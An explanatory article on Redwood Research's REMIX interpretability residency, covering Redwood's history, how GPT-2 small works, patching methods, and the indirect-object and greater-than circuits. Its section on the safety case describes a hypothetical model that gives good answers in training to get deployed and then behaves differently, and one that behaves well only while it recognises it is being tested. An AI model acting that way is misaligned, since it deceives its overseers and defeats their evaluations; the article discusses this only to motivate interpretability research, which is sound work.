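# Redwood Research's REMIX residency and its later departure from interpretability

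## Redwood Research, GPT-2 small and the idea of a circuit

The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) was a paid residency in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022–2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The residents, most of whom were new to the subject, tried to explain how small language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 small, carry out particular behaviours. Redwood Research, the nonprofit AI safety laboratory that ran the residency, had by then worked on interpretability for about a year. It moved on to other work during 2023, and its leaders have since said that they should not have taken up interpretability.

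### Redwood's first year

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt say that Redwood grew out of another project, which its founders dropped in mid-2021 to do experimental work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer, and Greenblatt joined around December 2021. They recorded the conversation about three and a half years later.

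In October 2021 Redwood Research had ten people on staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive. Thomas sat on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a group working on the theory of alignment, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also Redwood's main funder. It first recommended four grants totalling $9,420,000 and followed them with $10,700,000 over 18 months. According to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Redwood had also received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. This was a lot of money for a laboratory that had no published results at the start.

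Redwood Research meant to take ideas that theorists had proposed for aligning AI systems and find out how to make them work in practice. In 2021 it gave transparency as one example, so interpretability fell within the plan from the beginning. But in its first project, which started in August 2021 at Christiano's suggestion, Redwood took a language model that continues fan fiction and tried to make it never write a continuation in which someone gets injured, without making the prose worse. A second model, a classifier, estimated the chance that a proposed continuation described an injury. The system discarded any continuation that looked too risky and generated another.

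Redwood used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for behaviour that a future system must not show even once, such as "deceive your creators". Good behaviour on average would not be enough. The early classifier fell well short of this standard. In one failure from September 2021, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the classifier passed the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect."

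Redwood settled on adversarial training, a method described in Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022). People used a software tool to search for injurious continuations that the classifier would wrongly accept, and Redwood trained the classifier on what they found. According to Shlegeris, this made the classifier somewhat more robust than the baseline techniques did. The first public write-up made the results sound better than they were. Several people objected (Karnofsky most helpfully, Shlegeris says), and Redwood published a more cautious account with an apology.

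Meanwhile, Redwood had started to train other people. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, was a three-week course in Berkeley that Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure announced for January 2022, with travel, housing and food paid. Participants learned by building things, and in the second week they were to reconstruct GPT-2 from scratch. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* reports that the first round had 28 participants, and that Redwood hired three of them and three of the teaching assistants. Shlegeris remembers the first round as taking place in December 2021 with about 40 people, so his dates and figures from this period may be unreliable. For the second round, due in August 2022, Redwood promised more systematic material on interpreting transformers, because it had spent much of the time since the first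 round on that work.

### Why Redwood took up interpretability

In late 2021, Redwood split its research in two. One half continued the adversarial training and the other took up interpretability. Redwood made the split believing that its first project had gone pretty well, according to Shlegeris, who now calls that judgement perhaps premature.

Shlegeris chose interpretability partly because Anthropic, then a new AI company, had shared unpublished interpretability work with Redwood, and the direction looked promising. That work became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which came out on 22 December 2021. Christiano, whom Redwood consulted often, thought the idea was reasonable and had some initial suggestions for research. Shlegeris also believed that the work suited him, because he saw himself as "pretty mathy" and better than most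 people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts and designing experiments around them. He now regrets giving that last reason so much weight.

Such reasons can justify a first look at a field, but they give little indication of how much progress a laboratory would have to make before its results helped anyone make an AI system safer. Understanding what that would take requires some idea of what is inside a language model.

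### What happens inside GPT-2 small

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, with about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is tiny by present standards, but it writes grammatical English, and anyone can download it and inspect every parameter.

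GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its work on a text goes roughly like this.

1. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position, which every later component reads from and adds to.
2. The text then passes through 12 layers, each of which begins with 12 attention heads. A head moves information between positions. For each position it computes how much weight to give to that position and to every earlier one, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position in question.
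3. Each layer ends with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of 3,072 simple units called neurons. An MLP works on one position at a time and moves nothing between them. It too adds its result to the residual stream.
4. After the last layer the model converts the final vector at each position into 50,257 scores, one for each token that might come next. These scores are the logits.

A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

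p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(t)), where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary.

Dividing p(a) by p(b) cancels the sum, which leaves p(a)/p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)). So the difference between the two logits, called the logit difference, determines how much more likely one token is than the other, regardless of the other 50,255 tokens. It is a convenient measure of behaviour when a prompt has one right answer and one plausible wrong one, but a component that raises both answers' logits equally doesn't change it.

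The additions in the second and third steps matter a great deal for interpretability because they let researchers ask what each part of the model contributed to a given answer. Elhage and colleagues treated the heads of a layer as independent parts, each of which adds its own result to the residual stream. The final vector in GPT-2 small is then the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (plus some constant terms). Later parts still depend on earlier ones, because a head in layer 9 reads a stream that already includes the outputs of layers 1 to 8.

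### Circuits and how to look for them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The components in GPT-2 small are usually its attention heads and MLPs. A connection runs from one component to a later one that uses its output.

The idea of a circuit predates its use on language models. Working on image-recognition networks, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom in* that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Applied to GPT-2 small, the proposal implies that most of the model is irrelevant to a given behaviour, and that a person could describe in words what the remaining parts do.

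A behaviour might not have a circuit that people can understand. It might be spread thinly over the whole model, or a small set of parts might produce it in a way that nobody can put into words. Researchers also can't check every candidate circuit, because GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLPs have 2^156 subsets, about 10^47, even before counting the possible choices of connections. They therefore intervene on the model while it runs and observe how the output changes.

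The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Researchers can set the component's output to zero or to its average over many texts, which disturbs the rest of the model less. If the behaviour suffers, the component played some part in it, but ablation doesn't show what that part was. Suppose a head only signals that the next word should be a place name. Removing it might spoil the model's answers to questions about capital cities, even though the head holds no information about any particular country.

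Activation patching, a more precise method, replaces a component's internal value on one input with its value on another, to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher could compare the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" by measuring the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The numbers in this example are invented, as are heads A, B and C.

| Run (invented numbers) | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
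|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 |
| Italy prompt | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Italy prompt, head A's output from the France run | 13.0 | 11.8 | +1.2 |
| Italy prompt, head B's output from the France run | 10.6 | 13.5 | −2.9 |
| Italy prompt, head C's output from the France run | 12.4 | 11.9 | +0.5 |
| Italy prompt, heads A and C both from the France run | 13.8 | 11.2 | +2.6 |

On the France prompt, the model gives "Paris" about 55 times the probability of "Rome", since exp(4) is about 55. On the Italy prompt, it gives "Rome" about 20 times the probability of "Paris". The experimenter runs the France prompt first and stores every head's output at the final position, then runs the Italy prompt and overwrites only head A's output with the stored value. The logit difference rises from −3.0 to +1.2, which is 4.2 of the 7.0 points that separate the two prompts, or 60%. "Paris"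 is now more likely than "Rome", even though the prompt names Italy. Overwriting head B's output instead restores about 1%. So head A evidently carries information about which country the prompt names, while head B carries hardly any that affects the answer. The place-name head from the previous paragraph would score zero here, because its output is the same on both prompts.

Patching head C alone restores 50%. Patching A and C together restores 80%, less than the 110% sum of their separate effects, because their contributions partly overlap. Real networks have this kind of redundancy, which makes it hard to say how much of a behaviour belongs to any single head.

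A patching result doesn't explain anything by itself. It shows only that head A is important for this pair of prompts, under this measure. Further experiments are needed to support the claim that head A retrieves the country and outputs its capital. Researchers assemble a circuit by making dozens of such claims and fitting them together, as Redwood's team did in 2022 to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

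### The case from safety

This work matters to a safety laboratory because developers may not be able to judge an AI system well enough by what it says and does. Imagine two models that give the same good answers throughout training. The first does so because its goal is to do what its trainers want. The second has a different goal and gives good answers in order to be deployed, after which it will behave differently. A test that looks only at their answers in training can't distinguish them. But their weights and activations must differ somewhere, or they would also behave alike after deployment. Someone who understood the computation behind the answers could tell which model was which.

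Shlegeris says, roughly, that the hope is for developers to use extremely good interpretability to check whether an AI is plotting against its makers and, if it is, either not deploy it or change it into one that wishes them well. Adversarial training addresses the same danger without examining the model's internals, by searching for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. The search would fail if the model could recognise it and behaved well until it ended.

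GPT-2 small does not scheme against anyone, so work on it could only be practice for that check. The argument also depends mostly on the condition "extremely good". A circuit that explains most of what a model does on some task may be a real discovery about the model, but still be useless for detecting deception if the deception occurs in the part the circuit leaves out.

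## How the residency was set up and run

Max Nadeau, Xander Davies, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas invited applications for the residency on 27 October 2022, in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. They expected to accept 30 to 50 people, who would work in Berkeley during December, January or both, for at least a month. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which two AI safety researchers and some others published anonymously in spring 2023, puts Redwood's research staff at between 6 and 15 over the previous two years. The residents would therefore have outnumbered the research staff by at least two to one.

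### Who could apply

Redwood offered to cover travel and housing and to pay residents for their time. The organisers named no rate, but promised to explain the pay before asking anyone to commit. They preferred applicants who could stay longer than a month. They also wanted some to come early, learn the tools, stay for about two months and lead a team. Team leads would help other residents settle in and give them research advice, though they might have started only a few weeks earlier themselves.

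Applicants didn't need experience in interpretability, but they had to be comfortable with Python, linear algebra and the usual software for numerical work. When a reader asked how the requirements compared with those of MLAB, Redwood's earlier bootcamp, the organisers said that this time they expected familiarity with PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. Anyone who didn't yet understand transformers would have to work through preparatory material and build one before starting. The organisers were especially keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, because the work consists largely of thinking up ways a model might do something and narrowing them down by experiment. Applicants didn't have to belong to the effective altruism movement or intend to stay in alignment research.

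Selection involved a form, programming tests from the company Triplebyte, and an interview. Redwood first set the deadline for 8 November, less than two weeks after the announcement, then extended it to 13 November. Redwood couldn't guarantee work visas, though it was optimistic about visas for foreign students at American universities.

One reader, a junior software engineer on the East Coast who studied AI in their spare time, complained that no ordinary employer would give someone a month or two off for the residency. Another replied that several of their own employers would have agreed. But the terms favoured people who could free up their winter at short notice, such as students and people between jobs. This probably affected who came at least as much as the programming tests did.

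### The first week

Redwood planned to open the residency with a week of MLAB-style training, with prepared exercises and pair programming. It had some reason to trust the format, because participants in the second MLAB rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10 on average.

Much of the week depended on Redwood's own software library, which represents a model as a computational graph. The graph records every operation in the model and which later operations use its output. Suppose a researcher wants head C to receive head A's output from a different text, while every other component still receives A's original output. The researcher can add a second copy of A to the graph, run it on the other text, and connect C to the copy. Redwood thought such experiments would be painful and error-prone with other tools.

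The organisers sketched the five days as follows.

- On Monday, residents would learn the library by reading off the outputs of attention heads and altering them. They could do the same with virtual attention heads, which are pairs of heads in different layers whose combined effect resembles that of one extra head.
- On Tuesday, they would reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred: if the text contains "Maria Lopez", the head makes "Lopez" more likely after the next "Maria".
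- On Wednesday, they would return to the induction heads in the same model and investigate them with causal scrubbing, Redwood's test of an explanation.
- On Thursday, they would repeat some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The string "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not.
- On Friday, they would reproduce part of Redwood's work on how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

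Redwood had not yet published these investigations when it opened applications, so the residents would be learning from new research. They would spend all of the first week looking for answers that their teachers already had. From the second week, nobody would know whether the behaviour they were studying had a simple explanation.

### From exploration to internal review

After the training, residents would split into small groups to explain new behaviours, mostly in GPT-2 small, though a few might look at somewhat larger models. Redwood staff would direct the research by default, and residents did not need to arrive with a plan. The groups would also present their findings to one another for criticism.

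Each group would begin by exploring the model with whatever techniques it liked. It would then form a hypothesis about which components did what, test the hypothesis with causal scrubbing, and use the result to develop a more detailed and accurate version.

Suppose, as an invented example of this cycle, that a group wants to know what makes a model close a bracket. It finds a head that attends mostly to the opening bracket, and guesses that the head signals only that a bracket is open. If so, swapping the head's output between any two texts with an open bracket shouldn't change the model's behavior. When the group makes such swaps at random, the model's preference for the closing bracket, measured as a logit difference, drops from 3.0 to 1.8, so the head must carry other information too. The group guesses that it also signals how far back the bracket opened, and now swaps outputs only between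 texts where that distance is the same. The logit difference rises to 2.7, and the group looks for what explains the remaining 0.3.

Nadeau and colleagues thought such experiments unusually easy for empirical science. A researcher can rerun a model exactly, changing only one feature of the input, and measure almost any internal quantity. Interpreting the result is harder. The organisers quoted an unnamed Redwood researcher who described forming a vague idea, testing it and finding "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong". The researcher also warned that a careless test can rule out a hunch that is correct but incomplete. In the bracket example, a group that gave up at 1.8 would have discarded most of the right answer.

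Residents could explore freely, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that a group submitted to internal review. In causal scrubbing, an experimenter swaps every internal value that should be interchangeable if the proposed explanation is correct, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

This rule was a large part of why Redwood thought the residency possible. Until then, according to the organisers, interpretability had lacked a clear standard of evidence, and they would have expected a large group of researchers to produce unreliable work. Two groups might each present a plausible explanation of an attention head, backed by different experiments, and a reviewer would have had to work out separately what could show each explanation to be wrong. Causal scrubbing automatically derives a broad set of tests from the explanation itself, so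 a reviewer could start from a result that meant roughly the same thing for every group, which would save a great deal of time.

The saving mattered because reviewers were scarce. If the groups had two or three members, 30 to 50 residents would have meant 10 to 25 projects running at once, for a laboratory with at most about 15 researchers. But the organisers acknowledged that causal scrubbing can only reject an explanation, not confirm one. An explanation that claims very little is also hard to reject. So the test could catch some of the mistakes that staff would otherwise have had to find, but someone still had to judge which behaviours deserved a month's work and whether an explanation that passed had taught anyone anything, and first-time researchers need the most help with those judgements.

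The other preparations for working at this scale were tentative. Staff or contractors might work full time on the tools as problems came up. Redwood might also build a kind of wiki where groups could record what they noticed about particular parts of a model, similar to OpenAI's Microscope, an online collection of visualisations of neurons in image-recognition networks. The organisers intended to decide most of this as they went.

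### What Redwood wanted from it

Redwood hoped first for research results. It had traced in some detail how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, but didn't know how far the findings carried over to other tasks or models. More worked examples would help settle that, show how good the existing techniques were, and give Redwood material for building tools that automated some of the work. Studying new behaviours might also turn up surprises. In the indirect-object work, Redwood's researchers had found that some attention heads pass along the position of a piece of information as well as the information itself.

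Redwood also saw the residency as a way to train people and perhaps hire them. It expected the skills to be useful in other styles of interpretability and in machine learning generally. It also wanted practice at running a big research effort, because it thought someone might one day need to run "a huge collaborative alignment project".

In the announcement, Shlegeris estimated that the expected value of the research alone was worth the money, and probably the organisers' time as well. But he didn't fully trust this estimate, because it is odd to expect a large group of people to make progress together on problems like these. He therefore admitted that the decision rested partly on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", meaning training people and gaining experience with large projects.

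The advertisement was candid about this, which makes the residency harder to judge, because a programme that exists partly to train people can be worthwhile even if it produces no important paper. But someone who learned to trace circuits in GPT-2 small would be most useful to a laboratory that kept tracing circuits, and Redwood stopped doing so within the year. More general skills, such as designing a controlled experiment on a neural network, would remain useful, but residents could have learned those on other projects too.

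Shlegeris thought it plausible that further examples would become less useful after about ten more projects. By the rough count above, the residency might have reached that number in its first month. He also worried that Redwood picked behaviours because they looked easy to explain, but he still expected more work of this kind to be worth doing.

### What is known about the winter itself

Redwood Research later described REMIX on its website as a month-long programme that first ran in the winter of 2022–23. This wording allows for a second round, but Redwood no longer had an obvious reason to hold one after it changed direction in 2023.

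The number of people who attended is unconfirmed. Redwood's page has no attendance figure. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* refers to 30 to 50 junior staff, but that is the range from the announcement, and it looks more like a repetition of the plan than a head count. In answer to questions, the organisers said they would probably have most people arrive together in January, and would try to group the earlier arrivals so that they could do the training week with others. They added that coming only for November would probably not work. It is unclear whether the actual cohorts followed this plan.

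Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, held advising calls with several of the teams. With one team's agreement, he published a recording of their call as *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*. In it he talks to Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain about their project on how GPT-2 small reproduces text it has memorised. Nanda considers detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher one of the best ways to get better at research, and he released the call to find out whether feedback given to other people would be useful to an audience. At least some teams therefore had advice from outside Redwood. It isn't clear from the calls how much advice the teams got overall, and critics later said that many projects had too little.

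Redwood Research lists the repositories remix_public and rust_circuit_public on its public code page. Their names suggest that the first contains teaching or research material from the residency and the second contains Redwood's library for manipulating models. If so, other people could still inspect the tools after the programme ended.

Participants' accounts are scarce and contain little about the research. One wrote online, just after finishing the month, that "sometimes, life can just be an order of magnitude better". Another man, who had taken part in Redwood's training programmes and had worked or still worked there, thought the organisation spent too freely. He recalled unused servers running up bills of more than $10,000 before anyone shut them down, but didn't say whether they were connected to REMIX.

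The residents' later careers are also hard to trace. In spring 2023 a member of ARC Evals, which later became the AI testing organisation METR, called Redwood's programmes and applicant pool the group's biggest single source of hires. She counted three employees and two people on work trials. Her count also covers MLAB and people who had applied to Redwood or worked there, so it may include only one or two REMIX residents, or none. Nadeau, one of the organisers, later helped Open Philanthropy write a guide to 21 research directions in technical AI safety, as part of a call for proposals offering roughly $40 million.

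The clearest link between a resident and a published result is Oliver Hayman's work during REMIX on an early prototype of ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents the finished version. Its acknowledgements credit Hayman for the prototype and describe Redwood's support through REMIX as indispensable. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the credit to Hayman is specific, and it connects the residency to a method that needed much less of the manual work residents had come to Berkeley to do.

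## Circuits traced by hand in GPT-2 small

In November 2022, the month applications to REMIX closed, five Redwood researchers released the study that residents were to follow as an example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The researchers knew of no larger attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

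Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and the plausible wrong answer is John, the subject. The researchers chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, each a single token. Every template also had a version with the first two names swapped. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's average probability was only 49%, and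 most of the rest went to words that were neither name. The explanation covers how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

### One sentence through the circuit

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including it, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys match best. It then collects another vector, the value, from those positions. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one by changing where the later head attends or what it collects there.

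The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The heads work as follows in the example sentence.

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy in information about the word before.
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Four induction heads get the same result indirectly, by matching the second "John" with the information that the previous-token heads left at "went". Both classes thus indicate that the name has occurred before, and where.
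3. At "to", the last word, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They pass it into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
4. Also at "to", three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to the remaining name and raise its logit. On average "Mary" receives 59% of their attention.
5. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since training penalises a confident mistake heavily.
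6. Eight backup name mover heads contribute little as long as the name movers are working.

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each position in the text, but it involves 18% of the heads.

The induction heads unexpectedly supply a pointer to the first "John" instead of continuing a repeated pattern. The researchers tested how much the pointer mattered by patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. Some of these sentences swapped the positions of the two names, some used unrelated names, and some reversed the names' roles. This let them vary information about which name to avoid separately from information about which position to avoid.

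| Information about the name | Logit difference, original position | Logit difference, inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these figures fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is +1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is inverted. T is +1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the inverted one. With the original name and the inverted position, for example, the formula gives −1.32, while the measured value was −0.99. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, and when both are inverted, GPT-2 small's output favors "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position information also seems to be relative, because the logit difference hardly changed when the researchers patched in outputs from sentences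 with extra text at the front, which moved both Johns along together.

### Path patching

The researchers found the heads in reverse order, working back from the logits. Activation patching was not precise enough for this. In the earlier example of France and Italy, replacing head A's output changed the answer, but it didn't show whether A affected the answer directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen connections between components.

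Suppose they want to know whether head 8.6 matters because it changes the queries of the name movers.

1. They run the original sentence and a second one, built from the same template but with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head on both.
2. They run the original again, with head 8.6 set to its output from the second sentence and every other head held at its original output. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that would have passed through them. The MLPs recalculate as usual. The researchers record the queries that the name movers would have had in this run.
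3. They run the original a last time, insert only the recorded queries, and let everything later in the model respond normally.

If the logit difference falls a lot, the connection from head 8.6 to those queries is important. The researchers averaged each such measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs.

They first patched direct connections from heads to the logits, which turned up the name movers and the negative name movers. They then patched connections to the name movers' queries, which led to the S-inhibition heads, and continued back to the previous-token heads. At each stage they looked for separate evidence of what the heads did. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had less evidence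 for the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the paper lists several checks they skipped for lack of time.

Other people at Redwood then extended the method. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised it to any number of paths through a network, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The 2023 paper was also written by staff, and its acknowledgements include Redwood researchers but no mention of the residency.

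### Three criteria for a circuit

To test whether the circuit could do the task alone, the researchers disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but unrelated names. This average still shows where a name occurs, but not which name it is. They left the MLPs intact.

M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when only the named parts work normally. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

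- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** the two should stay alike when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** every part v of the circuit should matter in some setting. For each v there should be a subset K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

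Completeness is needed because a model may have spare routes to an answer. If a model has two identical routes, either of which is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if an experimenter removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers correctly.

The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. It also met the minimality criterion, although some heads had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

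The completeness results were mixed. There were too many possible subsets to check them all, so the researchers sampled them. The circuit and the model stayed close for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. The researchers then searched for damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, and some of those they found left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

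A comparison with a smaller circuit also shows that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an explanation includes everything the model uses. The smaller circuit had only 13 heads, half as many as the full one, and no backup or negative name movers. Yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. The full circuit was more complete under the easier tests, but both did about equally badly on subsets found by searching for damaging ones.

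The decision not to study the MLPs also leaves their role unexplained, even though the circuit needs them. GPT-2 small can do the task without any single MLP except the first, but it fails if all the later ones are disabled together.

Still, the researchers could use their account to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the right name too should cause errors. They tried passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in a middle sentence about her good day, and stop just before naming the person John gives milk to. The model now rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples by trial and error, without the explanation.

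### The heads that compensate

The name movers write the answer, so removing all three should have ruined the model's performance. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the researchers repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects that didn't already belong to another class, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two respond mainly to the subject. The negative name movers now reduced the model's tendency to give the right answer by less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase it.

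Wang and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. They didn't test this, and they left open why the effect occurs and how it works. Redwood Research cited the effect in the REMIX announcement to warn applicants that the mechanisms they would study were often surprisingly complex.

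The effect makes ablation a poor measure of importance. The three heads that do most of the final step look nearly dispensable when removed, because other heads that seem nearly irrelevant in the intact model replace them. For the same reason, disabling the heads responsible for an unwanted behaviour might not stop it.

### Greater-than, the residents' main paper

The clearest research result from the residency is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), a study of how GPT-2 small compares numbers. According to the paper, Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did their work as part of REMIX. Alexandre Variengien, a Redwood intern who had also worked on the indirect object circuit, supervised them. The three authors thank the residency for many of the paper's ideas, techniques and collaborations, and Redwood for paying for computing and travel after the residency.

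Its basic prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits most such years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues made 10,000 examples by filling this template with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as wars and pilgrimages, and start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. They left out years that the model represents as a single token, such as 1700.

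Because many answers are correct, they couldn't compare just two logits. If YY is the start year's last two digits and p(y) the probability of the two-digit ending y, their main measure is

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY.

GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on this measure, which runs from −1 to 1. The model also gave much more probability to the years just after the start year than to those just before it.

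They found the circuit by path patching, using a second sentence in which the start year always ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 will then favour years after 1701, many of which are wrong answers to the original prompt. The important components were the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11) and seven attention heads.

The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues found this by converting a head's output directly into vocabulary scores, as if it were the model's final vector. The highest-scoring token was the start year. The MLPs then make the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and the one in layer 11 does so for roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the war may last. The MLP in layer 8 affects the logits mostly through the other three. Patching its direct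 connection to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its connections through the later MLPs reduced it by 39%.

To test the circuit, the researchers supplied the original sentence along its paths and the 01 sentence everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the model's performance. When they reversed the inputs, it fell to −36.6%, so the circuit was necessary as well as mostly sufficient. The 89.5% can't be compared with the 87% for indirect objects, because the two studies measured performance differently and disabled the rest of the model in different ways.

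The account of the MLPs is less complete. Of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's MLP, most made almost no difference to the task. No single neuron could perform the comparison, since a neuron can only make one fixed pattern of scores stronger or weaker. Added together, the ten most important neurons roughly performed it. The vectors entering the MLPs were arranged in order of year. Removing the directions that carried this order hardly changed performance, even though the order had looked like the basis of the comparison. The researchers say they can't conclusively explain how the MLPs compute greater-than.

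### How far the greater-than circuit carries over

A circuit that handled only one sentence template would be of little interest, so Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts, with YY again standing for two digits.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small's answer | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | Keeps 98.8% of performance |
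| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | Keeps 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | Keeps 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | The model uses other components |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | The model uses the same circuit |

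The last two rows are the most informative. Prompting alone shows that GPT-2 small gets both wrong, but the circuit shows that it does so for different reasons. In the first case it fails to use a mechanism that would have given a correct answer, and in the second it uses that mechanism where it doesn't apply, as it also does with BC dates, where later years have smaller numbers.

Hanna and colleagues place the behaviour somewhere between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers. Their experiments can't rule out that the MLPs contain little more than a table of which two-digit numbers follow which, and that the rest of the circuit looks up the right entry. In *Google PhD Fellowship*, Hanna later called the study the first application of circuits to maths, though other researchers had already analysed arithmetic in small networks trained only for that.

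### Other work by residents

Few other publications credit the residency. The main one, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studies the Go program Leela Zero rather than a language model. Haoxing Du, who led the work, published it in 2023 while an intern at Redwood and names four REMIX residents who took part.

The study concerns ladders, in which each attacking move forces a reply until the defender reaches the edge of the board and loses the stones, unless a stone further along the path, called a ladder breaker, gets in the way. Leela Zero's network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Du found that one channel largely determined whether the network treated a ladder as broken. Patching that channel in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the effect, and patching the next most influential channel accounted for 15.7%.

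Explaining how the channel came to hold this information was much harder. Du found 154 important combinations of layer and channel, which together recovered only 31.5% of the effect. Du called the circuit "pretty small, but not small enough". Residents Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H contributed to this part of the study, and their project suggested that ladders running in other directions have similar channels. Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh began studying how the network rescues stones that are about to be captured.

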